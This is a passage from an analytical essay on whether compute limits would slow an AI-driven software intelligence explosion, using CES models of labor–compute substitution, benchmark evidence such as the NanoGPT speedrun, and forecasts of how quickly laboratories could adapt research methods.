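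Davidson found the objection compelling against the simple model, and it moved him further toward a ρ above −0.2. He thinks the objection is much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. He guesses that the number a laboratory can run has fallen slightly over a decade, while effective labor has grown about tenfold. Starting from equal weights, ρ = −0.4 would raise the output elasticity of experiments from 0.5 to about 0.72. Compute would be more of a bottleneck than before, but labor would still be useful, which seems roughly realistic to him. This version also explains why compute budgets grew, since a laboratory has to keep spending more to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

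A rough count is consistent with Davidson's guess. If the three researchers behind AlexNet had used their two GPUs all year, they could have run about 6,600 experiments at 1 percent of AlexNet's size, or 2,200 each. OpenAI's 2024 spending outside final training runs would have paid for about 1,100 experiments at 1 percent of GPT-4.5's cost. The company had well over a thousand employees, so that is at most about one experiment per employee.

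Whitfill objected to a different step in Greenblatt's argument, pointing out that relative prices also changed enormously, so σ can't be inferred from uneven growth in the inputs alone. This is correct, but the price change alone does not reconcile Greenblatt's figures with a low σ for raw compute. If researchers became 250 times as expensive relative to compute in ten years, the same trend gives about 1,300 times in 13 years. With a σ of 0.71, compute per researcher would then have risen about 160-fold. Greenblatt's figures imply a rise of 10,000- to 100,000-fold, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.3 to 1.6 if nothing else changed. Better algorithms and a growing weight on compute could account for part of that rise, so this range is not a measurement of σ.

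### One slow researcher, an abacus and a slow-thinking staff

Greenblatt also tested the model on imaginary companies. The first has today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could assume equal weights and ρ = −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times faster than Bob. Real companies already progress far faster than that. The second company has today's staff but only an abacus for compute, and the same formula would imply that modern chips could barely help.

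Davidson replied that equal weights are reasonable only when neither input is already a severe bottleneck. Bob's employer would not pay for more chips, and the company with the abacus would gain nothing from another researcher, but real laboratories pay a lot for both chips and researchers. Davidson's reply holds up when the formula starts from today's conditions. If a real company has a thousand researchers who each work ten times faster than Bob, then with ρ = −0.4 Bob is about 1,900 times slower than the company, and the ceiling is more than 10,000 times Bob's pace.

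Another participant doubted that high pay shows how much researchers add to progress. Famous hires help a company attract investors, and a small lead over competitors can bring large profits, so a company might pay a lot for a modest speedup. If so, the weight on labor could be well below one half.

Davidson had more difficulty with the thought experiment about slow-thinking staff. Greenblatt imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. By symmetry, a company whose employees think ten times faster and all match OpenAI's best should progress at least ten times faster. It would be a surprising coincidence if the benefits of better labor stopped at exactly the level of today's researchers.

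Davidson answered that a low σ between labor and near-frontier experiments implies that the slow company has more compute than it can use, so its staff would never ask for more. OpenAI's researchers do ask for more, which is evidence that they are closer to the point where experiments limit progress. But he admits that he does not believe the slow company would run out of uses for compute. It could search over designs automatically or run all its experiments at a larger scale, and evolution produced intelligence with almost no thought. He calls this probably the best argument against that version of the model, though a defender could accept the implication.

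Greenblatt's argument from symmetry is weaker than his doubts about the coincidence. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a tenfold loss of labor slows research by a factor of 4.1, while a tenfold gain speeds it up by a factor of 2.4. Because the gains shrink gradually, adding labor can help less than losing it would hurt, even if today's researchers are not at any special point.

### Automation would not simply run history backward

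Greenblatt thinks a low limit on labor's contribution might still hold in a model that treats labor and compute differently. More compute would always help, but labor could multiply progress only up to a fixed limit, however much compute there was. This would happen if, past some point, nobody could improve the design of a given experiment and running more small experiments was always worse than running bigger ones. He finds the idea somewhat plausible but dislikes the implication that labor eventually becomes worthless even when compute grows alongside it. Davidson finds that implication less strange but doubts the limit would matter before research was ten times faster.

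A model like this could fit the whole record since 2012, because compute was becoming abundant over that period. Compute took over work that people had done, such as designing features. Automation would make labor abundant instead, and laboratories would need labor to take over work that experiments do now. Cheaper labor would not make hand-designed features competitive again unless AI systems could design much better ones than people did.

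If raw compute is the right input, automation would return research to a familiar mix of inputs. On Greenblatt's figures, multiplying labor by a thousand on a fixed stock of chips would bring compute per unit of labor back to about its level in 2016, when AI research was progressing well. If near-frontier experiments are the right input, automation would continue the existing trend toward fewer experiments per worker. In 2024, OpenAI had enough compute for roughly one such experiment per employee. With a thousand times as much labor and the same chips, it would have enough for one per thousand workers, a ratio at which no laboratory has ever done research.

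## Why might the elasticity fall as automation proceeds?

As a laboratory gets more labor, that labor may become worse at replacing compute. In the discussion of the forum post he wrote with Wu, Whitfill suggested that if the elasticity σ falls over time, AI progress could explode for a while and then fizzle once σ drops below 1.

A small change to the earlier menu of rigid methods produces this pattern. In that menu, the compute (*a*) and labor (*b*) that a method needs per result always multiply to 1, so a laboratory with one unit of compute and L units of labor gets √L results. If every method also needs at least 0.2 units of compute per result, output still follows √L until labor has grown 25-fold, when the best method has a = 0.2 and b = 5 and the laboratory gets five results. Those five results use all the compute, so adding more labor doesn't raise output. σ is 1 before that point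 and 0 after it. A laboratory with 20 times its original labor would correctly measure σ as 1 but couldn't detect the coming limit from its data.

The next table puts this into Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithmic quality, A, with φ = 0.8 and λ = 1, and gives the growth rate of A as a multiple of its starting rate. It assumes that AI systems do all the research, so labor grows in proportion to A, and that better algorithms do not reduce the compute each experiment needs.

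| A and labor, relative to the start | σ = 1 throughout | σ = 1 up to 25, then 0 | σ = 0.71 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3,125 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With the compute floor, growth accelerates until labor has risen 25-fold and then slows, as Whitfill described. The last column rises and falls in much the same way, even though σ is constant there. As labor accumulates, its output elasticity drops from 0.5 toward zero, and growth stops accelerating once that elasticity reaches 0.2. Growth that accelerates and then slows is therefore not evidence that σ has fallen. Some of the reasons people give for expecting σ to fall are reasons to expect a bottleneck to tighten while σ stays the same.

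### Using up the cheap ideas

Labs will probably adopt the easiest compute-saving methods first. If the remaining ones are much harder to find, extra labor will replace less compute than it did at first.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples. AI agents can reach only the lower ones, but pick them more cheaply. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree after spending x_H on people and x_A on agents is

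h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where r_H and r_A measure how fast each finds apples per dollar.

Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the apples and find them five times as fast as people do for the same money. With a small budget, agents leave 62 percent of all the apples unpicked and people leave 82 percent. With five times that budget, agents leave 40 percent and people leave 37 percent. If the budget then doubles, people leave only 14 percent, but agents still leave 40 percent. Running an agent twice therefore doesn't double its value, and further progress by agents requires a model that can reach more apples. On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty thought that in March 2026 agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck.

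This model does not directly imply a falling σ, because it leaves out the compute that experiments need. When ideas run out, a lab gets less from any mix of labor and compute. σ falls only if the remaining ideas depend more on compute than the ones already found. Cunningham and Shetty give a reason to expect this. They think agents will struggle most with pre-training, where testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of compute, and do better at improving prompts and scaffolds, which they can test with little compute. If so, agents would use up the ideas that take little compute to test and leave the ones that take a lot.

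The best data on exhaustion come from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. From May 2024 to April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much work this took. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58 percent because they fell short of what the contributors reported. This gave about 16 hours per 1 percent, which at $150 an hour is roughly the $2,500 mentioned earlier.

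Speedrun contributors did run out of easy ideas. Each 1 percent cut in training time cost only about $200 in the early records, which mostly borrowed techniques that other researchers had already developed. The cost then rose to about $2,500, but it stayed there while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. An April note by METR (2026), which classified the first 77 records, suggests that contributors kept going partly by inventing new techniques. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an idea invented for the speedrun, compared with a third of the later ones, and deep ideas kept appearing until near the end of the 77.

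AI agents made little progress on record 78. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, for inference and experiments together, and five days to improve on it. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 and 1 percent faster, mostly by adjusting settings. METR calculates that people would have achieved more with the same money once the budget exceeded about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These thresholds depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 percent speedup, the threshold for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400.

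The agents also used far more compute relative to labor than people did. Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, probably less than a tenth of what their time was worth, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR attributes the difference to its own setup, which gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. The agents' higher compute share is not evidence of a falling σ, because a laboratory with a constant σ below 1 would also spend a larger share on experiments as thinking became cheaper.

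METR did not test newer models such as Opus 5, or people working with agents (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Newer models appear to need less compute. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 20 models each chose experiments for eight small research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human expert to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

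That is a good reply to the argument from exhaustion, because better thinking is still replacing more and more compute. However, the models' final scores, which aren't adjusted for compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. In the apple-picking model, newer agents need fewer experiments to pick the apples they can reach, but their reach is growing more slowly than their efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may be too small to require invention.

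### When only the experiments are left

AI might take over coding, planning and analysis one task at a time, until running experiments is almost the only part of research that still limits progress. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this kind of automation. (He is not the Chad Jones of the earlier sections.) In his model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and machines can do some of them. "Machines" include laboratory equipment as well as AI. The elasticity between tasks is constant, and his main examples set it at 0.5, in line with the median estimate from a study of hundreds of scientific fields. With that value, machines' share of research spending is

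1 / (1 + √C · (1 − g)/g)

where g is the share of tasks that machines do and C is how many times cheaper they are than people at those tasks.

| Tasks done by machines | Cost advantage of machines | Machines' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 33% |
| 50% | 16 | 20% |
| 80% | 16 | 50% |

The measured elasticity of substitution (σ) can fall when automation slows, even if the true elasticity is constant. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and machines become four times cheaper relative to people. If machines keep doing half the tasks, their share of spending falls from 33 to 20 percent and the number of machines per person doubles. An economist who compares quantities with prices then correctly estimates σ at 0.5. If machines also take over more tasks, until they do 80 percent, their share of spending rises to 50 percent and the number of machines per person rises eightfold, so the same calculation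 gives 1.5. Once automation slows, the estimate falls back toward 0.5, which looks as if substitution has become harder.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar model to AI research, with a constant σ of 0.61 between tasks. Tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on research output, and automation raises it. By the paper's formula, the ceiling is about six times what people could achieve alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do nine tenths. Once AI can do enough of the tasks, people and AI systems share some of them, and research output is the sum of their work. People and AI systems are then perfect substitutes at the margin, so automation makes substitution easier in this model. But the model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments, and experiments would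 still be scarce after all the thinking was automated.

Benjamin Jones's formula indicates how severe that shortage could be. If experiments take two thirds of a laboratory's research budget and σ is 0.5, free and unlimited thinking would make research 2.25 times as fast. Part of that gain comes from using the money saved on thinking to run more experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory couldn't run more experiments, and research would be only 1.5 times as fast. Jones expects very large gains from AI in fields that are almost entirely cognitive, such as software design, and smaller gains where experiments matter more. Judging by its budgets, AI research belongs in the second group.

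These limits are compatible with a constant σ. For σ to fall, the experiments that labor can't replace have to take up a growing part of the work. Suppose each result needs a final test that always uses 0.2 units of compute, and exploratory runs that use 0.8/*b* units if the laboratory puts *b* units of labor into planning them. The table shows what happens as labor grows and compute stays at one unit.

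| Labor | Results | Share of compute used by final tests | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 83 | 4.2 | 83% | 0.58 |
| 980 | 4.9 | 98% | 0.51 |

Here σ does fall, because labor replaces the exploratory runs and leaves the final tests. A forecaster who measured σ as 0.90 at the start and held it fixed would predict 11.5 results in the last row instead of 4.9.

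However, AI systems might learn to predict the final tests too. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same project. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the last score will repeat and the unavoidable error from random variation in training. If the trend continues, they will close 90 percent of it by about October 2030. A prediction with only the unavoidable error would be at least as informative as running the experiment once. But these experiments were small, and the models were given earlier results, so a laboratory would still have to run some experiments.

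### Tests that grow with the frontier

Small experiments can mislead researchers about large models, and this may get worse as models become more capable. A team that wants to train a model for month-long projects might learn little from a small model that can't finish a day's work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that it is still unclear whether experiments need more compute as frontier training runs grow.

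If they do, the bottleneck could become much tighter without any change in σ. If the largest training run grows tenfold while research compute and the extrapolation factor stay the same, the laboratory can run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, research would then proceed at only 0.57 times today's pace, even with unlimited labor.

σ between labor and compute falls if methods based on small tests stop working altogether. In the compute-floor example, a laboratory with 16 times its original labor uses 0.25 units of compute per result and gets four results, and σ is 1. If the floor then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the laboratory can no longer use that method. It gets only 2.5 results, and σ is 0, although its labor and compute are the same as before.

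With a fixed stock of chips, however, the largest run can't keep growing unless the laboratory trains for longer or takes chips from other work. Some discoveries from small models also carry over to much larger ones. Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters during training, came from the NanoGPT speedrun. Cunningham and Shetty note that the developers of Kimi K2 later used it for a trillion-parameter model, about 8,000 times the size of the speedrun's. Muon is a conspicuous success, though, and METR expects that tricks that help only small models probably won't transfer.

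### Time that labor can't shorten

Some experiments take weeks no matter how many researchers are waiting for the results, and GPT-4.5's training probably took months. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts at a task, can also be slow, because long tasks take time to attempt and later attempts build on earlier ones.

Suppose each step of a project takes ten days of thinking and a 30-day run, and each step depends on the result of the last. Ten steps take 400 days. If thinking took no time, they would still take 300, so the project would be only a third faster. Extra researchers who work in parallel may speed it up by even less.

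This kind of delay implies a low σ, but not a falling one. The pace of the project is one divided by the sum of thinking time and running time. This is a CES function of the speeds of thinking and running, with ρ = −1, so σ stays at 0.5 however fast the thinking gets. σ would fall if a laboratory that can now avoid long runs could no longer do so, for example because reinforcement learning on very long tasks had become the only way to improve its models.

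Some evidence suggests that doing things in sequence matters. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up AI software, compared one long agent run with the best of two or four shorter runs that together used the same chip time. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all six with GPT-6 Astra but only three of six with Claude Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Delays between an improvement and the resulting gain in research capability also slow the larger feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the length of this delay separately from the size of the gain, so a strong feedback loop can still be slow.

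Laboratories can shorten the wait by making training more efficient. If the 30-day run needed a tenth of the compute, the same chips could finish it in three days. If thinking were also instant, each step would take three days instead of 40. Better researchers also need fewer rounds. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks ran one experiment at a time on a single chip, so Opus 5.5's advantage means it reached the expert's score in less than half the chip time.

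It is less clear that more thinking by the same model helps. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then needed about 1.4 times less compute to reach the same score, but the confidence interval for that factor ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, or no saving.

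## Could research methods change fast enough to matter?

A laboratory with abundant AI labor would probably find research methods suited to that abundance eventually, which is why σ is higher in the long run. But a software intelligence explosion might be over before then. Energy-saving technology took years to spread after the oil shocks, while some forecasters expect an explosion to take a year or less.

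### How long would an explosion last?

In his Forethought article, Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance to a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this rise would compress at least five years of progress into less than one.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate a software intelligence explosion. They start from AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would then produce three or more years of AI progress within a year, and a 40 percent chance within four months. For ten or more years of progress, they estimate a chance of about 20 percent within a year and about 10 percent within four months. They have little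 confidence in the exact numbers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expected superintelligence to arrive about a year after AI outperformed the best human programmers. Their 80 percent interval ran from three months to more than 70 years. They have since replaced that forecast with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), where Lifland gives superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving within a year of fully automated coding and a 60 percent chance of arriving within three. Laboratories might therefore have anywhere from a few months to several years to adapt their methods.

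### The case for fast reorganization

Davidson suggests that reorganizing research might take days or weeks because AI researchers would think so quickly. One that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in 12 days. A laboratory also doesn't need to rebuild factories, because the same chips can run many kinds of experiment, and it can give every copy of an AI researcher new instructions at once.

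Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, make a version of Greenblatt's argument that if slower staff would greatly hold a laboratory back, fast AI researchers should greatly speed it up. One reader objected that today's methods suit today's mix of labor and compute. The reader argued that a company that suddenly had far more compute per researcher would struggle to use it, whereas one that had always had that much might spread its training runs over so many chips that they finished in a day. The reader thought an automated laboratory would face a similar mismatch, but would probably have enough fast labor to fix it.

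That argument is convincing for whatever part of the problem thinking can solve. The rest depends on how long it takes to test whether new methods work.

### Which stages does faster thinking shorten?

To adopt a new research method, a laboratory has to think of it, write the code, test it, and become confident enough to rely on it at full scale. *Pseudocode for the model*, an unsigned draft of a simulation of AI progress, divides up a single experiment in a similar way:

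total time = experiment design + software design + programming + m × run time + analysis

The factor m starts at 1 and falls as teams get better at monitoring their runs. Better AI speeds up every other stage directly, but it can shorten the running time only by lowering m. The simulation also includes research taste, or how well a team chooses experiments. A team with a taste of 5 considers five random candidates and runs the best one. Better taste gives the team more progress from each run but doesn't shorten the run.

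Coding is probably the easiest stage to shorten. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI better than the best programmers would make coding about 100 times as fast but research overall only five times as fast, because teams would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

The share of time a laboratory must initially spend on coding to get that fivefold speedup depends on how flexible its research is. If every project needs the same steps in sequence, the share is 81 percent. METR (2026), in a July note on how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic, considers a Cobb–Douglas formula in which code and other work can partly replace each other. With that formula, the share is only 35 percent, because the laboratory can use plentiful code in place of some of the other work.

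Evidence about real agents mostly covers the early stages. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that many AI researchers claim AI already speeds up their work, but that the size of the effect is unclear. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.5 chose experiments well enough to match the best human expert with less than half the compute, so agents can shorten testing on small problems. No one seems to have measured whether they shorten the last stage, when a laboratory decides to commit a frontier training run to a new method.

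### Six runs of eight weeks

An invented example shows how much that last stage could matter. Suppose a laboratory wants to replace most of its large experiments with predictions from small ones. Before relying on the predictions, it checks them against six large training runs of eight weeks each, and designs each run using the results of the previous one. The checks take 48 weeks, no matter how many researchers the laboratory has or how fast they think.

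| Runs needed | Length of each run | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 weeks | 48 weeks |
| 6 | 4 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 2 | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 2 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |

If the explosion lasts a year, the method in the first row is ready four weeks before it ends, and the method in the last row is ready ten months before it ends.

Doing all six runs at once wouldn't save time if each already uses all the chips available for checks. Each run would get a sixth of the chips and take six times as long, so the checks would still take 48 weeks. The team also couldn't use the results of one run to design the next.

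Better researchers could reduce the number of runs, since a team that understands why a method works needs fewer checks, and better algorithms could shorten each run. But a laboratory that uses a gain in efficiency to shorten runs can't also use it to train a better model, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If training became twice as efficient after every run and the laboratory used the whole gain for speed, the six runs would take 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 weeks, or just under 16 weeks in total. Efficiency would have to double five times in that period. Forethought also warns that this works only if the laboratory can spread training over enough chips.

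Another option is to make the largest training run smaller. The LessWrong version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that AI researchers could aim for a run of about 10^25 operations, which might mean using 1,000 times less training compute. In principle, that would shorten an eight-week run to about 80 minutes on the same chips. The laboratory could then test new methods at full scale many times a week, but it might not get their full benefit if it later trained a larger model.

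### How long have new methods taken?

The history of machine learning gives a rough idea of how long these delays last when humans do the research. The table lists four methods that make better use of compute and, for each, a notable later model from a different developer that used it.

| Method | Published | Later model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture-of-experts layers | January 2017 | Mixtral, December 2023 | almost 7 years |
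| Chinchilla scaling | March 2022 | Llama, February 2023 | 11 months |
| μTransfer | March 2022 | Cerebras-GPT, March 2023 | 12 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves compute. Google researchers developed the 2017 version, and the company built several large mixture-of-experts models before Mixtral made the approach popular among developers of open models. Wider adoption took years partly because these models were harder to train and needed a lot of memory, not only because developers were waiting for proof that the idea worked. A method can also take much longer to reach general use than to get its first notable adoption. Four years after the μTransfer paper, Zhou and colleagues were still testing whether μTransfer was the best way to set learning rates for large models.

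An automated laboratory could probably move much faster than this, because the gaps include time when people hadn't read the paper, had other priorities or were waiting for their next large training run. But fast adoption can lock in a mistake that more testing would have caught. OpenAI published its first scaling laws in January 2020, and its GPT-3 paper that May cited them as a reason to train a very large model on relatively little data. Those laws called for too little data, and Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish the Chinchilla correction until 2022.

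The nine months Muon took give a better idea of how long testing takes. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K2, first tried Muon on a model with 16 billion parameters and published the results in February 2025. In larger runs, some values inside the attention mechanism grew out of control, and Moonshot had to find a fix before training the trillion-parameter K2. Faster researchers might have found the fix sooner or even predicted the problem, but if they hadn't predicted it, they would still have needed a large run to discover it.

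### What forecasting models leave out

Davidson and Houlden set σ at 1 from the moment AI takes over research, in effect assuming that laboratories have already adapted. By their formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for an initial speedup of about 15. With σ = 0.71 and the same increase in effective labor, progress would be only 4.3 times as fast. Their simulations allow for a slow start by drawing the initial speedup from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, returns to research fall as software approaches its limits, but σ stays at 1.

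The newer model from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group treats coding labor and experimental compute as slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.155, or a σ of 0.87. Lifland acknowledges in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that laboratories with vast amounts of labor could shift to research that needs less compute, and that this "isn't modeled". The model gives a 26 percent chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of automated coding, which Lifland raises to 30 percent by judgment. His two main reasons are this possible shift in research and the possibility that AI could also automate hardware research and the wider economy.

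*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, includes adjustment costs, but they apply to expanding compute and other capital. Its users choose how strongly AI and human work complement each other.

The earlier menu of rigid methods can show what happens when methods take time to change. Each method on that menu has a σ of 0, but a laboratory that can switch freely between them gets √L results from one unit of compute and L units of labor. Suppose labor grows tenfold every 16 weeks until it levels off in week 48 at 1,000 times its original level. The laboratory keeps developing methods for its current amount of labor, but each comes into use only after a delay. The table shows the pace of research as a multiple of the starting pace.

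| Delay before a method comes into use | Week 16 | Week 32 | Week 48 | Week 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 weeks | 1.8 | 5.6 | 18 | 32 |
| 16 weeks | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 48 weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |

With a delay of 48 weeks, a forecaster who assumed a σ of 1 would be wrong by a factor of 32 when labor stopped growing, but right a year later. The effect of a delay also depends on how fast labor grows. In week 48, an eight-week delay reduces the pace by a factor of 1.8, but it would reduce the pace by a factor of ten if labor were still growing tenfold every four weeks.

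The table treats the growth of labor as given, but in a software intelligence explosion AI labor grows because research succeeds. If methods lag, research slows, AI labor grows more slowly, and methods have time to catch up. Slow adaptation would therefore probably prolong an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as the long-run σ is high enough for progress to speed up again once methods are ready.

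Other delays would give laboratories time to adapt. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, an intelligence explosion takes about five months if laboratories never have to retrain their models from scratch. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems smarter than people would have to produce better training data than any that exists, which would slow an explosion without stopping it. But retraining would use chips that laboratories need for large runs to check new methods, so some of the extra time would be hard to use.

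Laboratories would also have more time to change their methods if automation were gradual. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute per unit of effective labor stays roughly constant if AI is on course to automate 99 percent of AI research by about 2034, because the supply of chips grows along with effective labor. Laboratories would then have little need for new methods that save compute. If automation is faster, the ratio falls, and laboratories would have a greater need for those methods but less time to develop them.

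## What evidence would show whether the elasticity is shifting?

Forecasters make different predictions about figures that a laboratory could record as it automates its research, depending on whether they expect σ to stay constant, rise or fall. The table compares these predictions for a period when labor, including AI labor, grows much faster than the supply of chips. An accepted improvement is a change that the laboratory adopts for its main models.

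| Observation | σ stays below 1 | σ rises toward 1 | σ starts near 1 and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of research spending | Falls steadily | Falls, then levels off or recovers | Holds steady, then drops |
| Size of experiments relative to the largest run | Changes little | Shrinks as small runs become more informative | Shrinks, then stops shrinking |
| Compute per accepted improvement | Falls toward a floor | Keeps falling | Falls, then stops abruptly |
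| Pace of research | Levels off | Lags behind labor, then catches up | Speeds up, then levels off |

A falling labor share can indicate either substitutes or complements, depending on which input became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu point out that it implies substitutes if the other input is raw compute, which became cheaper relative to researchers, and complements if the other input is near-frontier experiments, which became more expensive. Automation makes labor the cheaper input, so a labor share that fell as research was automated would imply complements.

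To see whether σ is changing, an economist could plot the log of the ratio of labor spending to compute spending against the log of the ratof labor's price to compute's price. If σ is constant, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1 − σ. When labor becomes ten times cheaper relative to compute, relative spending on labor falls by a factor of 3.2 at σ = 0.5 and stays the same at σ = 1. A bend in the line would suggest that σ had changed, although a change in the weight α or in the efficiency of either input could also bend it.

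Compute per accepted improvement is closer to what forecasters care about. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, unlimited labor can at most halve it, while at σ = 1 a hundred times as much labor reduces it to a tenth. But it also rises when ideas get harder to find and falls when better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Both changes affect every team in a laboratory, so comparing teams that have different amounts of labor at the same time is more informative than following one team over time.

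Counts of experiments are hard to interpret without knowing how large the experiments were. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. That could mean researchers had switched to smaller experiments, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. If, for example, compute per experimenter had tripled while experiments per experimenter doubled, the average experiment would have become 50 percent larger.

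### Splitting chips between thinking and experiments

Once AI systems do most of the research, a laboratory's use of its own chips could reveal σ without any data on wages or chip prices. Suppose the laboratory uses I chips to run AI researchers and K chips for experiments, and the total is fixed. Each chip in the first group supplies A units of research labor, so the pace of research is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)(A·I)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

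At the best split, moving one more chip from experiments to AI researchers neither raises nor lowers output:

(1 − α) · A^ρ · I^(ρ−1) = α · K^(ρ−1)

Because 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, and ρσ equals σ − 1, this gives

I/K = [(1 − α)/α]^σ · A^(σ−1)

When A rises, each unit of thinking takes fewer chips. The laboratory can do the same amount of thinking with fewer chips, but it also has a reason to do more thinking. When σ is below 1, the first effect is larger and chips move to experiments. A tenfold gain in A multiplies I/K, the ratio of chips running AI researchers to chips running experiments, by 0.32 at σ = 0.5, by 1 at σ = 1 and by 10 at σ = 2. A laboratory that started with an even split would end up with 24, 50 or 91 percent of its chips running AI researchers.

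The test could also detect a change in σ, because the slope of log(I/K) against log A is σ − 1. If one tenfold gain in A cut I/K to a third and the next left it unchanged, σ would have risen from about 0.5 to about 1, provided α had not changed.

The laboratory would have to measure A on its own research tasks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress disagree by an order of magnitude. One estimate it cites, based on the prices of openly released models, is that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year.

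Experiments can become more efficient too. If each chip used for experiments does the work of B chips, the ratio depends on (A/B)^(σ−1). When A and B grow equally fast, the best split stays the same whatever σ is, so the test gives no information.

### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for a family of models, reported that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Taken at face value, that increase would imply a σ of around 9 under the chip-allocation formula if A grew 3.2-fold a year, or about 1.8-fold over the six months. Even if A had risen tenfold, σ would have to be 3. Whitfill and Wu's main estimate with raw compute as the input is only 2.58, so something other than substitution between thinking and experiments probably explains most of the increase.

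The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol, the largest model in the family, adapted its own post-training setup to the smaller Luna and launched the training job. An OpenAI employee said the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. AI was most likely replacing human labor here, since Sol saved the researchers' time but the laboratory still had to run the training.

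Adding people to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose human and AI labor are perfect substitutes, the weights are equal, and the laboratory has one unit of human labor and one unit of chips. The best share of chips for AI researchers is then

(A^σ − 1)/(A^σ + A)

where A = 1 is the point at which AI researchers first become worth running.

| AI efficiency, A | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
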